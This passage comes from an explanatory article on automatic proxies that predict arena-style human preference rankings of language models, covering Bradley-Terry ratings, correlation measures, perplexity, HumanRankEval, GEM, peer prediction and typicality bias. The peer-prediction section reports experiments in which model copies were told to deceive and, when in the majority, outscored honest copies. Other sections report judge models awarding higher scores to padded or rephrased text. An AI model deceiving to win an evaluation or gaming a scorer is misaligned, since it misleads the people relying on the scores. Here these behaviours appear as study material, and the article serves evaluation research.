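# Automatic proxies for human preference rankings of language models, and how they are tested for length and style effects

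## What does a proxy for human preference try to predict?

A human preference ranking is an ordering of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, based on people's choices between their answers. These choices usually come from an arena, a website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Developers cite their models' places in these rankings, and researchers use the rankings to check cheaper tests. But votes come in too slowly for a team that wants to compare twenty versions of a model this week. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are scores that a computer calculates without new votes to predict the human preference ranking. Some proxies use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, while others use a model to judge answers in place of a voter.

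### How an arena collects votes

The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The site draws two models, sends both whatever the visitor types, and hides their names until the visitor votes. The answers appear side by side. Visitors who cannot choose after the first exchange can keep chatting until they prefer one model, or can press "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked visitors to compare answers rather than grade them because they saw no way to get so many people to apply the same grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

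The steps in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, are still much the same, but the rules for counting votes have changed more. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists a filter added in September 2025 that drops votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns. Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which the site had begun turning into two-model battles. Arena found that the model on the left had an advantage in these votes, as did a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. It now estimates and subtracts both advantages, which are unrelated to the answers.

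A proxy has to predict the preferences of whoever visited the arena, on whatever they asked. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, point out that these visitors' votes are noisy and record preference, not correctness. Companies can also tune their models to the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the arena, and argues that unequal access to arena data lets some developers overfit to it. Arena's *FAQ* presents the testing of codenamed, unreleased models as a way for the public to influence which versions move forward. Either way, a proxy that predicted the ranking perfectly would reproduce any effects of that tuning.

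### From votes to ratings

Votes have to be combined into a ranking by a rating method, since most visitors see only a few pairs of models and some pairs are compared far more often than others. At first the site used Elo, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, which makes little sense for language models that do not change between votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the research group that then ran the site, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model because it gives steadier ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

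The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one number, its rating, and turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. On the scale that arenas borrowed from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Suppose A stands 100 points above B. The exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.562, and one divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. A gap of 200 points gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives odds of ten to one. Only differences count. Adding 50 points to every rating changes no prediction, so the level of the numbers is a convention: *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the arena's code, shows a starting value of 1000.

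Fitting the model means working backwards from votes to ratings. A computer tries out different ratings and, for each vote, gives them a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual result. With a 100-point gap, the penalty is 0.446 if the favourite wins and 1.022 if it loses. The published ratings are those with the lowest total penalty over all votes. A tie can count as half a win for each side, as Han and Kim treat it. The ratings also give predictions for pairs that no visitor has seen. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

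The gaps at the top of a real leaderboard are small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the site's open ranking code, lists the top ten models from one public set of votes. The first is rated 1124 and the tenth 1061, so by the formula the first should beat the tenth only about 59% of the time.

Ratings are also uncertain, and the arena's ranks account for this. Chiang and colleagues give a model rank 1 plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies wholly above its own. Under this rule, the 95% intervals in the printed top ten put the leader alone in first place and the next five models in a tie for second. If a proxy orders those five differently, it disagrees with the arena about an order that the votes had not settled. Ranks are less certain when there are fewer votes. On LMArena's *Text Arena*, in a table dated December 21, 2025, the model in first place had 1503 ± 47 points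 from 179 votes, and its possible rank ran from 1 to 38.

### The scores that stand in for voters

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It can score existing text in the same way, by assigning a probability to each token in the text given the tokens before it. The logarithm of the product of these probabilities is the log-likelihood of the text.

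If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64, and the natural logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, is −4.159. The surprise score is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, here 1.386 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A lower surprise score means a more predictable text. Perplexity is the exponential of the surprise score, here exactly 4, so the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

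Ranking texts by total log-likelihood can give the opposite result to ranking them by surprise score, because the surprise score is divided by length. Adding a fourth token with probability 0.5 lowers the log-likelihood to −4.852, so the text as a whole becomes less probable. It also lowers the surprise score to 1.213, so the text becomes more predictable per token.

The reader model is the model whose probabilities are used to calculate the surprise score. It can be the model under test, reading text that somebody else wrote, in which case a low score shows that the model under test is good at predicting that text. It can also be a fixed outside model that reads the answers of all the competitors, and then a low score shows that a competitor's answers are easy to predict.

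Two other tools, judge models and reward models, evaluate answers. A judge model is a language model prompted to choose between answers or grade them. A reward model is trained on human choices to give each answer a numerical score. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, it scores the two answers in a pair separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

### Measuring agreement

Once a proxy has scored every model, the researcher computes the correlation between those scores and the human ratings, which is a number between −1 and 1. Three kinds of correlation are in use, and their values can differ widely. The following example uses five invented models.

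| Model | Human rating | Human rank | Proxy score | Proxy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1250 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| B | 1240 | 2 | 74 | 1 |
| C | 1230 | 3 | 71 | 4 |
| D | 1220 | 4 | 73 | 2 |
| E | 1000 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves and asks how close the points lie to a straight line. In this table it is 0.99.

Spearman correlation throws the scores away and uses only the ranks. With no ties, one squares each model's difference in rank and adds the squares up (4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 10), and the formula is

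$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.5$$

Kendall correlation is calculated from pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs. The proxy puts seven pairs in the same order as the voters and three in the opposite order, so the correlation is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

The 0.99 correlation comes almost entirely from model E. E is far below the other four models in both columns, and that one distant point determines the line. Among the other four, which are presumably the models anyone wanted to compare, the proxy orders three pairs correctly and three incorrectly, as expected by chance. Rank correlations reduce the problem but don't remove it, since E still supplies four easy pairs out of ten. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, propose a stricter version of Kendall's rank correlation. It counts only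 pairs of models whose human ratings lie within a chosen distance of each other, and it excludes pairs whose confidence intervals overlap, so that a proxy isn't penalized for missing a difference that the human votes hadn't established.

Kendall's correlation is also the easiest to convert into a count of wrongly ordered pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs, so a value of 0.89 means two pairs are in the wrong order, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means fifteen. A low surprise score means the text is predictable, so a proxy based on surprise can have a strong negative correlation with human rankings and still predict them well.

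### Right about answers, wrong about models

Besides the order of models, a proxy can try to predict which answer a voter picked in a single battle. Gao and colleagues define accuracy on this task as the share of answer pairs on which the prediction matches the human choice. A proxy with high accuracy may still rank models poorly.

A proxy can predict more individual battles correctly than another and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose voters compare models A and B 10,000 times and A wins 5,500. One proxy gets a random 40% of these battles wrong. It keeps about 3,300 of A's wins and turns about 1,800 of B's wins into wins for A, so A ends up with about 5,100 wins and correctly ranks first. A second proxy gets only 10% wrong, but all 1,000 errors fall on battles that A had won, so it gives A 4,500 wins and incorrectly ranks B first.

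*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tests judge models on whole rankings because accuracy measures how many errors a judge makes, but not how those errors are spread across the competing models. Random errors shrink every gap between models but largely cancel out, while errors that keep favouring the same model add up.

Han and Kim recently measured both levels on the same votes. They took 4,000 arena battles among nine models and had five judge models decide each battle twice, with the answers in swapped order. If the two verdicts did not pick the same winner, they recorded a tie. For single battles they used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median kappa was low, at 0.22. Yet two of the judges, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, produced rankings that had a Kendall correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. Two others reached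 0.67, and the last, GPT-6 Luna, only 0.17. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its result. Nine models is also a small number to rank. Han and Kim found that random disagreement alone could have produced each of the five correlations, so the correlations alone cannot show whether a judge is biased. A breakdown by company could show this. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two judges from the same company, Anthropic, ranked it fourth.

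How well a proxy recovers the human ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs and differed only in where the other 40% fell. Judges that erred on close pairs recovered the ranking much better than judges that erred on lopsided ones. The Bradley-Terry loss explains why. In the earlier example, the loss was 0.446 when the favourite won and 1.022 for an upset. The difference, 0.576, is the 100-point gap in natural-logarithm units, and it would be zero for two equal models. Reversing a verdict therefore barely affects the fit when the models are nearly equal, but distorts it more as the gap between them grows.

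A similar pattern appeared with real judges, though the texts were school texts that teachers had compared for readability, not chatbot answers. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings were about equally good, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' judgments, so Gemma's unreliability on close pairs did little harm to its ranking.

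### Why length and formatting are under suspicion

The errors to worry about are those that recur across a model's battles, and its habits of presentation recur in the same way. Some models write four paragraphs where others write one, and some use headings, bold type and bullet points even to answer a yes-or-no question. These habits come from training and appear across thousands of unrelated prompts, so they are properties of the model, just as its rating is.

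Length and formatting also correlate with votes. In 2024 the arena's operators considered the correlation serious enough to publish a second version of their ranking, which adjusts for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and list items. LMSYS (2024) describes it as an attempt to separate style from substance. The correlation may vary by type of task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and it returned to unadjusted ratings for search while it studied the difference.

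Presentation is easy to change. A developer can double the length of a model's answers with one line of instruction, without adding to the model's knowledge. If voters prefer the longer answers, the model's rating rises. If a proxy also gives longer answers higher scores, it will agree with the rating even though the change improved nothing.

In that last case, length is a confound, meaning a variable related to both the proxy and the human preference that can make them agree without the proxy measuring quality. This could plausibly happen with the surprise score. Later tokens are often easier to predict because the reader model has more context, so long answers may get lower surprise scores. If voters also like long answers, models with low surprise scores will rank high, and the correlation will seem to show that voters prefer predictable text when it is due entirely to length.

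Length can also be a mediator, a variable through which quality affects preference. For example, a user asks how to recover a deleted file, and one model gives the three steps that work while the other gives only the first step. The voter prefers the better answer because it is complete, which also makes it longer. Removing the advantage that came with length therefore also removes some of the real difference between the models.

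Win rates and answer lengths alone don't show whether voters favored a model for its longer answers or for the useful content in them. Say model A beats model B in 60% of battles, and a regression with a term for the difference in length (or, for formatting, terms for headings, bold type and lists) estimates that A would win 50% at equal length. The 50% figure is fairer if A was padding its answers, but 60% is fairer if A was including steps that B left out. The regression gives 50% in both cases because it uses only who won and how long the answers were. Arena's adjustment for the advantage of the left-hand position is uncontroversial because position isn't part of an answer's quality. Objecting to a length adjustment is reasonable because the extra words may be useful, and settling the objection takes some evidence about what they contain.

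## Can models be ranked by the probabilities they give to other people's text?

A model's habits of length and formatting cannot raise its score on a test in which it writes nothing. In one such test, researchers show the model text that people wrote and record the probabilities it assigns to the words. Google tested its Meena chatbot this way in 2020. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls such a text a reference, meaning that people wrote or checked it and it serves as a standard. In another test, the ranked model does write an answer, and a separate reader model predicts the reference twice, once with the answer and once without it. The more the answer improves the prediction, the higher it scores.

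### Meena's perplexity and its human ratings

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained the chatbot Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To compare versions quickly, they measured each version's perplexity on conversations kept out of the training data. Lower perplexity means that a version predicts the text better.

They also paid crowd workers to rate Meena's replies. A worker decided whether a reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it would fit dozens of other conversations. The final rating was the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. To show why specificity mattered, the team used a bot that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement.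 Workers found 70% of the bot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. None of the bot's replies were specific, so its average was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

Across versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variance in the average rating in free conversations and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. Lower perplexity went with higher ratings, so the correlations were about −0.96 and −0.97. The relation was nearly linear, though Adiwardana and colleagues did not know whether it would continue below 10.2, the lowest perplexity they reached.

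This was an easy case because the versions were similar. They had learned from the same data and used the same decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into a reply. They differed mainly in size, architecture and length of training, all of which affect how well a model learns the same conversations.

Decoding alone can change human ratings a great deal. Adiwardana and colleagues changed how the best version of their model sampled words, which raised its rating in free conversation from 72% to 74%. Adding a rule that discarded repetitive replies raised it to 79%, halfway from 72% to the 86% that people scored when talking to each other. Neither change affects the probabilities the model gives to held-out text, so perplexity could not have predicted the improvement.

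Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a log-likelihood of −100. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 40, the first has a surprise score of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a surprise score of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2.

Developers still compare base models, which have had no chat training, by how well they predict held-out text. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by the AI company Magic, reports that the company's latest model beat every publicly available open base model on perplexity tests. These tests measure how well a model predicts text and involve no human preferences. The Meena study used human judgments, but they were ratings of single replies from one family of chatbots, not votes between competing models.

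### HumanRankEval

A model could predict all human writing well without giving good answers more probability than bad ones. Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024) built *HumanRankEval* to test whether models give better answers more probability. They collected questions from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, where users answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. They took 500 questions on each of 14 topics, ranging from Python and Java to physics and the English language. For each question they kept the four answers with the most votes, requiring at least 40 votes in total and five per answer. This gave them 7,000 questions and 28,000 answers with over 700,000 votes.

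The tested model reads a question followed by one of its answers, and its score for that answer is the log-likelihood per character:

$$\ell(a) = \frac{1}{C_a}\sum_{t=1}^{T_a}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ to $a_{T_a}$ are the tokens of the answer, and $C_a$ is the number of characters in the answer. Dividing by $C_a$ adjusts for length, and counting characters instead of tokens keeps differences in token size from affecting the result.

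HumanRankEval then correlates the four scores with the four vote counts. Suppose the answers have 80, 40, 20 and 10 votes, and the model gives them −0.50, −0.60, −0.55 and −0.65 per character. The Pearson correlation is 0.79, because the model's scores put the best and worst answers in the right places but swap the middle two. The model's HumanRankEval score is the average correlation over all 7,000 questions.

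Gritta and colleagues tested open models of up to 16 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models scored higher. Average scores for seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, rose with size, and on 11 of the 14 topics the score rose at every step. To test the scores against human preference rather than model size, the team compared the scores of instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on requests and suitable responses, with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings from November 2023. The Pearson correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers, and 0.85 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of mostly knowledge tests.

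If the comparison covered ten models, a correlation of 0.96 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.99, which includes both of the other results, so these differences could be due to chance. The agreement also depends on the type of correlation, falling from 0.96 with Pearson to 0.85 with Spearman. Gritta and colleagues prefer Pearson because votes and likelihoods are continuous and because it separated models of different sizes more cleanly.

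Instruction tuning usually raised the score. Camel-5B, for example, scored well above Palmyra-5B, its base model. Llama2-Chat-7B also scored higher than the larger but untuned Llama2-13B, which ranked above it on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across base and tuned models together, the score's correlation with the leaderboard was only 0.3. The coding model CodeLlama-Instruct, however, gained little from tuning. Gritta and colleagues suspect the cause is its training data, some of which another language model had written.

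The improvement from tuning is surprising because the tuned model writes nothing during the test. One possible explanation is that some models had trained on the same websites. Gritta and colleagues checked the published descriptions of Camel, Vicuna and several others and found no instruction tuning on these sources, yet those models improved too. They also argue that uneven contamination would have lowered the correlation with the arena. This second argument is weaker because they are using the agreement they want to establish as evidence that the test is clean.

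The tester needs each ranked model's token probabilities for text that somebody else wrote. Gritta and colleagues left out proprietary models for this reason, so the method can't cover many of the models at the top of an arena.

### Better answers, worse likelihoods

Models that write preferred answers may not give preferred answers higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked whether models trained on human choices between pairs of answers gave the chosen answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Most of the models did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known tuned models were right on 40% to 42% of pairs by total likelihood, and on 53% or 54% after dividing by length. The first figures are below chance partly because people tend to choose the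 longer answer, and longer answers have lower total likelihoods.

The training method accounts for part of the failure. It starts from an existing model and limits how far the new one may move away from it. If the training worked perfectly, the new model's probabilities for the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

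where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ is the share of raters who chose $y_w$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Say 75% of raters chose the first answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. The last factor is then 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. If the starting model made the chosen answer a thousand times less probable than the other, perfect training would make it 59 times more probable. If the starting gap was a factor of a million, the chosen answer would still be the less probable one. A factor of a million isn't extreme for long texts, since over 200 tokens it amounts to only 0.07 nats per token.

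Actual training did much worse than this ideal. With length-adjusted likelihoods, perfect training should typically have given the four models above an accuracy between 73% and 98%. Actual training rarely reversed the order of a pair, so the starting model largely determined the result.

Chen and colleagues also compared this accuracy with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answers beat a baseline's. The two rose and fell together early in training, but became anti-correlated once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, so a version that wrote better answers could have lower accuracy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a general reason why the two measures might disagree. The pairs in an accuracy test may be texts that the model would hardly ever produce, so the order it gives them need not affect anything a user sees.

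This is compatible with the 0.96 correlation for HumanRankEval. Models of different sizes and makers can differ in many ways that affect both their likelihoods and their arena ratings, and averaging over 7,000 questions can bring out a small advantage. Chen and colleagues followed versions of one model through training, where the differences are narrower. But Gritta and colleagues recommend HumanRankEval for fast iteration during development, which usually means comparing versions of one model, and the results of Chen and colleagues give the most reason for caution about that use.

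### GEM: how much does an answer help to predict another?

The ranked model's probabilities are unnecessary if it writes an answer and a different model does the reading. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, applied this idea to reviews of scientific papers, for which there is no single correct text. If a review identifies real strengths and faults in a paper, reading it should make another person's review of the same paper easier to predict. Their score, called GEM, is

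$$\text{GEM}(x,y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

where $x$ is the review under test, $y$ is the reference review, and both probabilities come from the reader model. Averaged over many papers, this estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, which is the amount that one set reveals about the other.

For example, if a reference has three tokens, the reader model might give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 without the tested review, for a product of 0.01. With the review, it might give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, for a product of 0.1. The reference is then ten times more probable, so the review scores the natural logarithm of ten, or 2.30 nats. A review of an unrelated paper might leave the product at 0.01 and score zero, while a misleading one that lowered it to 0.005 would score −0.69. The score subtracts the reference's log probability without the review, so a review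 doesn't score highly merely because the reference is full of stock phrases that any reader model would predict.

Two reviews can still help predict each other because they share a style, so GPT-4o rewrites and summarises both in a standard form before scoring. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the reader model the paper's abstract in both terms of the score, so repeating information from the abstract doesn't raise the tested review's score.

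Xu and colleagues first checked the scores against an instructor's grades of A, B or C for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The reader model was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. GEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.431 with the grades, and GEM-S had 0.479. Without the rewriting step, the correlation was 0.300. GPT-4o, prompted to grade the reviews directly, had the highest correlation, at 0.537.

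GEM's advantage appeared when the team altered reviews of 300 conference papers. The table gives the average change in each score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review based on the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
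| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

A good score should fall in the first three rows, where the review loses information, and should not rise in the last three, where it gains none. GPT-4o was more sensitive than GEM to missing sentences, but it gave higher grades to reviews that were padded, polished, or written fluently from the abstract alone. The summarising step probably explains part of GEM's resistance to padding, since a summary is likely to drop the filler before the text reaches the reader model.

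To rank models, the team had each one review the conference papers and averaged its GEM scores against human reviews. Within the Llama and Claude families, larger models tended to score higher, and newer versions usually beat older ones of similar size. This supports GEM as a measure of capability, but the comparison did not include Arena ratings, so it doesn't show that GEM predicts human preference between models. The ranking also depended on what information the reader model was given. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer, but the human reviewers came first once the reader model had a list of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated.

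GEM needs token probabilities only from the reader model, so it can rank proprietary models such as Claude 3 Opus. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reader with a 70-billion-parameter one hardly changed the ranking, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. But the references need to contain original human judgment. If reviewers had all submitted GPT-4o's reviews as their own, GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score.

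### Can rewriting still raise the score?

In theory, mutual-information scores should resist padding and polish, because rewriting an answer without any new information about the task cannot increase its true mutual information with the reference. Nobody can calculate the true value, but Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that if the average score is always within $\varepsilon$ of it, for the original answers and any rewritten ones, rewriting can raise the average by at most $2\varepsilon$. But a reader model may be least accurate on the odd texts that someone writes to exploit it, so the error has to be tested.

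The same work treats GEM as one of many designs, which differ in their measure of information, how they estimate it, the unit of text, and the source of predictions. GEM works on tokens and takes its predictions from the reader model's probabilities. One of the new designs splits the reference into separate claims and asks a judge model whether the answer supports each one. The score is the support for these claims minus the support for claims from an unrelated reference. With simple averaging, an answer that supports three of five claims in its own reference and one of five in the unrelated one would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Generic remarks gain little, because they support both references about equally. This design relies on the judge model's verdicts and needs no token probabilities.

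The researchers tested these scores on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. On the four with numerical human ratings, GEM's Spearman correlations with those ratings were 0.46 and 0.48 for peer reviews but only 0.14 for summaries and 0.11 for medical answers. The claim-based score did better on summaries (0.21) and medical answers (0.23) but worse on one of the peer-review sets (0.20). Judge models that graded the texts directly had the highest correlation on every dataset, up to 0.63.

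The judges were also by far the easiest to manipulate. In 30 tests with rephrasing, padding or changes of tone, the four judge models each wrongly gave significantly higher scores in 18 to 26. GEM failed seven, and the claim-based score failed none. GEM's failures included padding on one dataset and rephrasing on another, although it had passed both kinds of test in 2024. It probably failed the rephrasing test because the new instructions allowed a language model to reorganise the review, which could make the review easier to match with the reference. The increase in GEM's score was small, at 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5-mini and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

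A score can also pass a manipulation test by being insensitive to everything. In an older design, a judge model decides only whether two whole texts describe the same item. That score also passed all 30 manipulation tests, but it failed to drop significantly in 15 of 37 tests that removed or corrupted information. The claim-based score failed only three of those 37, so insensitivity doesn't explain its resistance to manipulation.

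The human ratings in this work measure the quality of single texts, so they don't show whether the scores would correctly rank the models that wrote the texts.

### Using the competitors as references

Peer prediction does without human references and uses the competitors' answers in their place. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have every ranked model answer the same question. A separate reader model, which they call the expert, then predicts each model's answer with and without seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored and $A_t$ is the one to be predicted, $A_s$ earns

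$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

This is GEM's formula with a competitor's answer as the reference. The program sums these amounts over all the answers to be predicted, and over all the experts if there are several. Assuming the models and experts share prior beliefs about how answers relate, a model cannot raise its expected score by answering dishonestly while the others answer honestly.

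Qiu and colleagues ranked three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. The expert, Mistral-7B, was smaller than all three. The largest model tended to score highest and the smallest lowest. This tendency held across many subjects, which is stronger evidence than one overall ranking would be, because three models have only six possible orders. The method uses only the expert's token probabilities, so it also works for closed models. It is slower than using a judge model. A run over the questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours with two 8-billion-parameter competitors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, while grading one such competitor with a judge of the same size took 10 to 30.

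A small expert can work better than a large one. An expert that could answer the question itself gains little from reading a competitor's answer, while a weaker one relies on it heavily, so the difference between a helpful and a misleading answer is larger. In a test on four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with the correctness of individual answers, compared with −0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are usually low when one of the variables can only be right or wrong. That explains a small correlation but not the negative one, which means that an unsuitable expert can favour wrong answers.

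A model's score also depends on the other models it competes against. The researchers ran four copies of Llama-3.1 8B with Mistral-7B as the expert and instructed some copies to deceive. When one copy was deceptive, it scored below the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

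The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues validated their scores against correctness, honesty and model size, but not against human votes. Arena questions can come from subjects where higher scores did not go with higher accuracy, so a good result in mathematics is weak evidence that peer prediction would reproduce an arena's ranking.

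## Do people prefer predictable answers?

The simplest predictability proxy uses a fixed reader model to measure how surprising each competitor's answers are, given the questions, and ranks the competitor with the lowest average surprise first. It needs no reference text and doesn't compare competitors' answers with each other. It takes little compute and, like GEM, works for closed models. But it can match a human ranking only if people tend to choose the more predictable of two answers, across topics, voters and levels of quality.

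It isn't clear that people prefer predictable answers. An answer in broken English is hard for a reader model to predict, and people dislike it, so predictability matches preference in that case. A new joke is also hard to predict, but people may like it better than one they have heard before.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the most direct argument that people prefer predictable text. They wanted to explain why a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. They attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar, predictable text when correctness is equal. They base the idea on older findings in psychology, such as that people come to like what they see often and tend to believe statements that are easy to read.

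In their model, a rater's preference for answer $y$ to question $x$ follows a score

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the question. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. When a rater compares two equally useful answers to the same question, the usefulness and noise terms cancel. Only $\alpha$ times the difference in log-likelihood remains, and the Bradley-Terry model turns that into a probability of preference.

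To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, then checked whether the answer rated more helpful also had the higher log-likelihood per token. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the reader model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. Both estimates had a margin of 0.07, so the bias was clearly above zero.

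If the coefficient is in nats per token, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an answer one nat per token more predictable than its rival should win 64% of the time. One nat is a large gap, since it makes the average token 2.7 times as probable. With a gap of 0.2 nats, the more predictable answer should win only 53% of the time. An effect that small would be hard to notice in single votes, but it could change a ranking if one model's answers were always more predictable.

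One of two correct answers may still be more useful because it is clearer or more complete, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability because much of its training text was well edited. The equation also has no term for length, so if longer answers have a higher likelihood per token and raters find them more helpful, part of $\alpha$ is an effect of length.

The theory in *Verbalized Sampling* also suggests how predictability and human ratings could become correlated across models even if voters didn't care about predictability. If developers train a model perfectly on biased preferences, its probabilities become proportional to

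$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ again sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Say $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, so $\gamma$ is 2. If one of two equally good jokes was three times as probable as the other before training, it is nine times as probable afterwards. (The fitted value of 0.57 can't go into this formula directly, because the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer and the fit used likelihood per token.) Training on human choices therefore makes a model's answers more predictable as a side effect. A thoroughly trained chatbot might beat a lightly trained one because it follows instructions better, and have a lower surprise score as well.

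Not all training narrows a model's output in this way. Experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) showed that training on example answers can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

Less typical answers are also not necessarily worse. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking a model for several at once, together with their probabilities. Averaged over the models they tested, this raised a measure of diversity for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, while the quality grade fell only from 84.0 to 82.8. For poems, diversity rose from 11.4 to 21.9 and quality fell from 61.9 to 61.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality instead of people, which is a weakness here because judge models may themselves be biased toward predictable text.

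### Predictability and the judgments of 25 raters

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, chose 50 requests from real chatbot users that had no single correct answer. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the two answers in each of ten pairs. The study collected this many opinions because one person's opinion is weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

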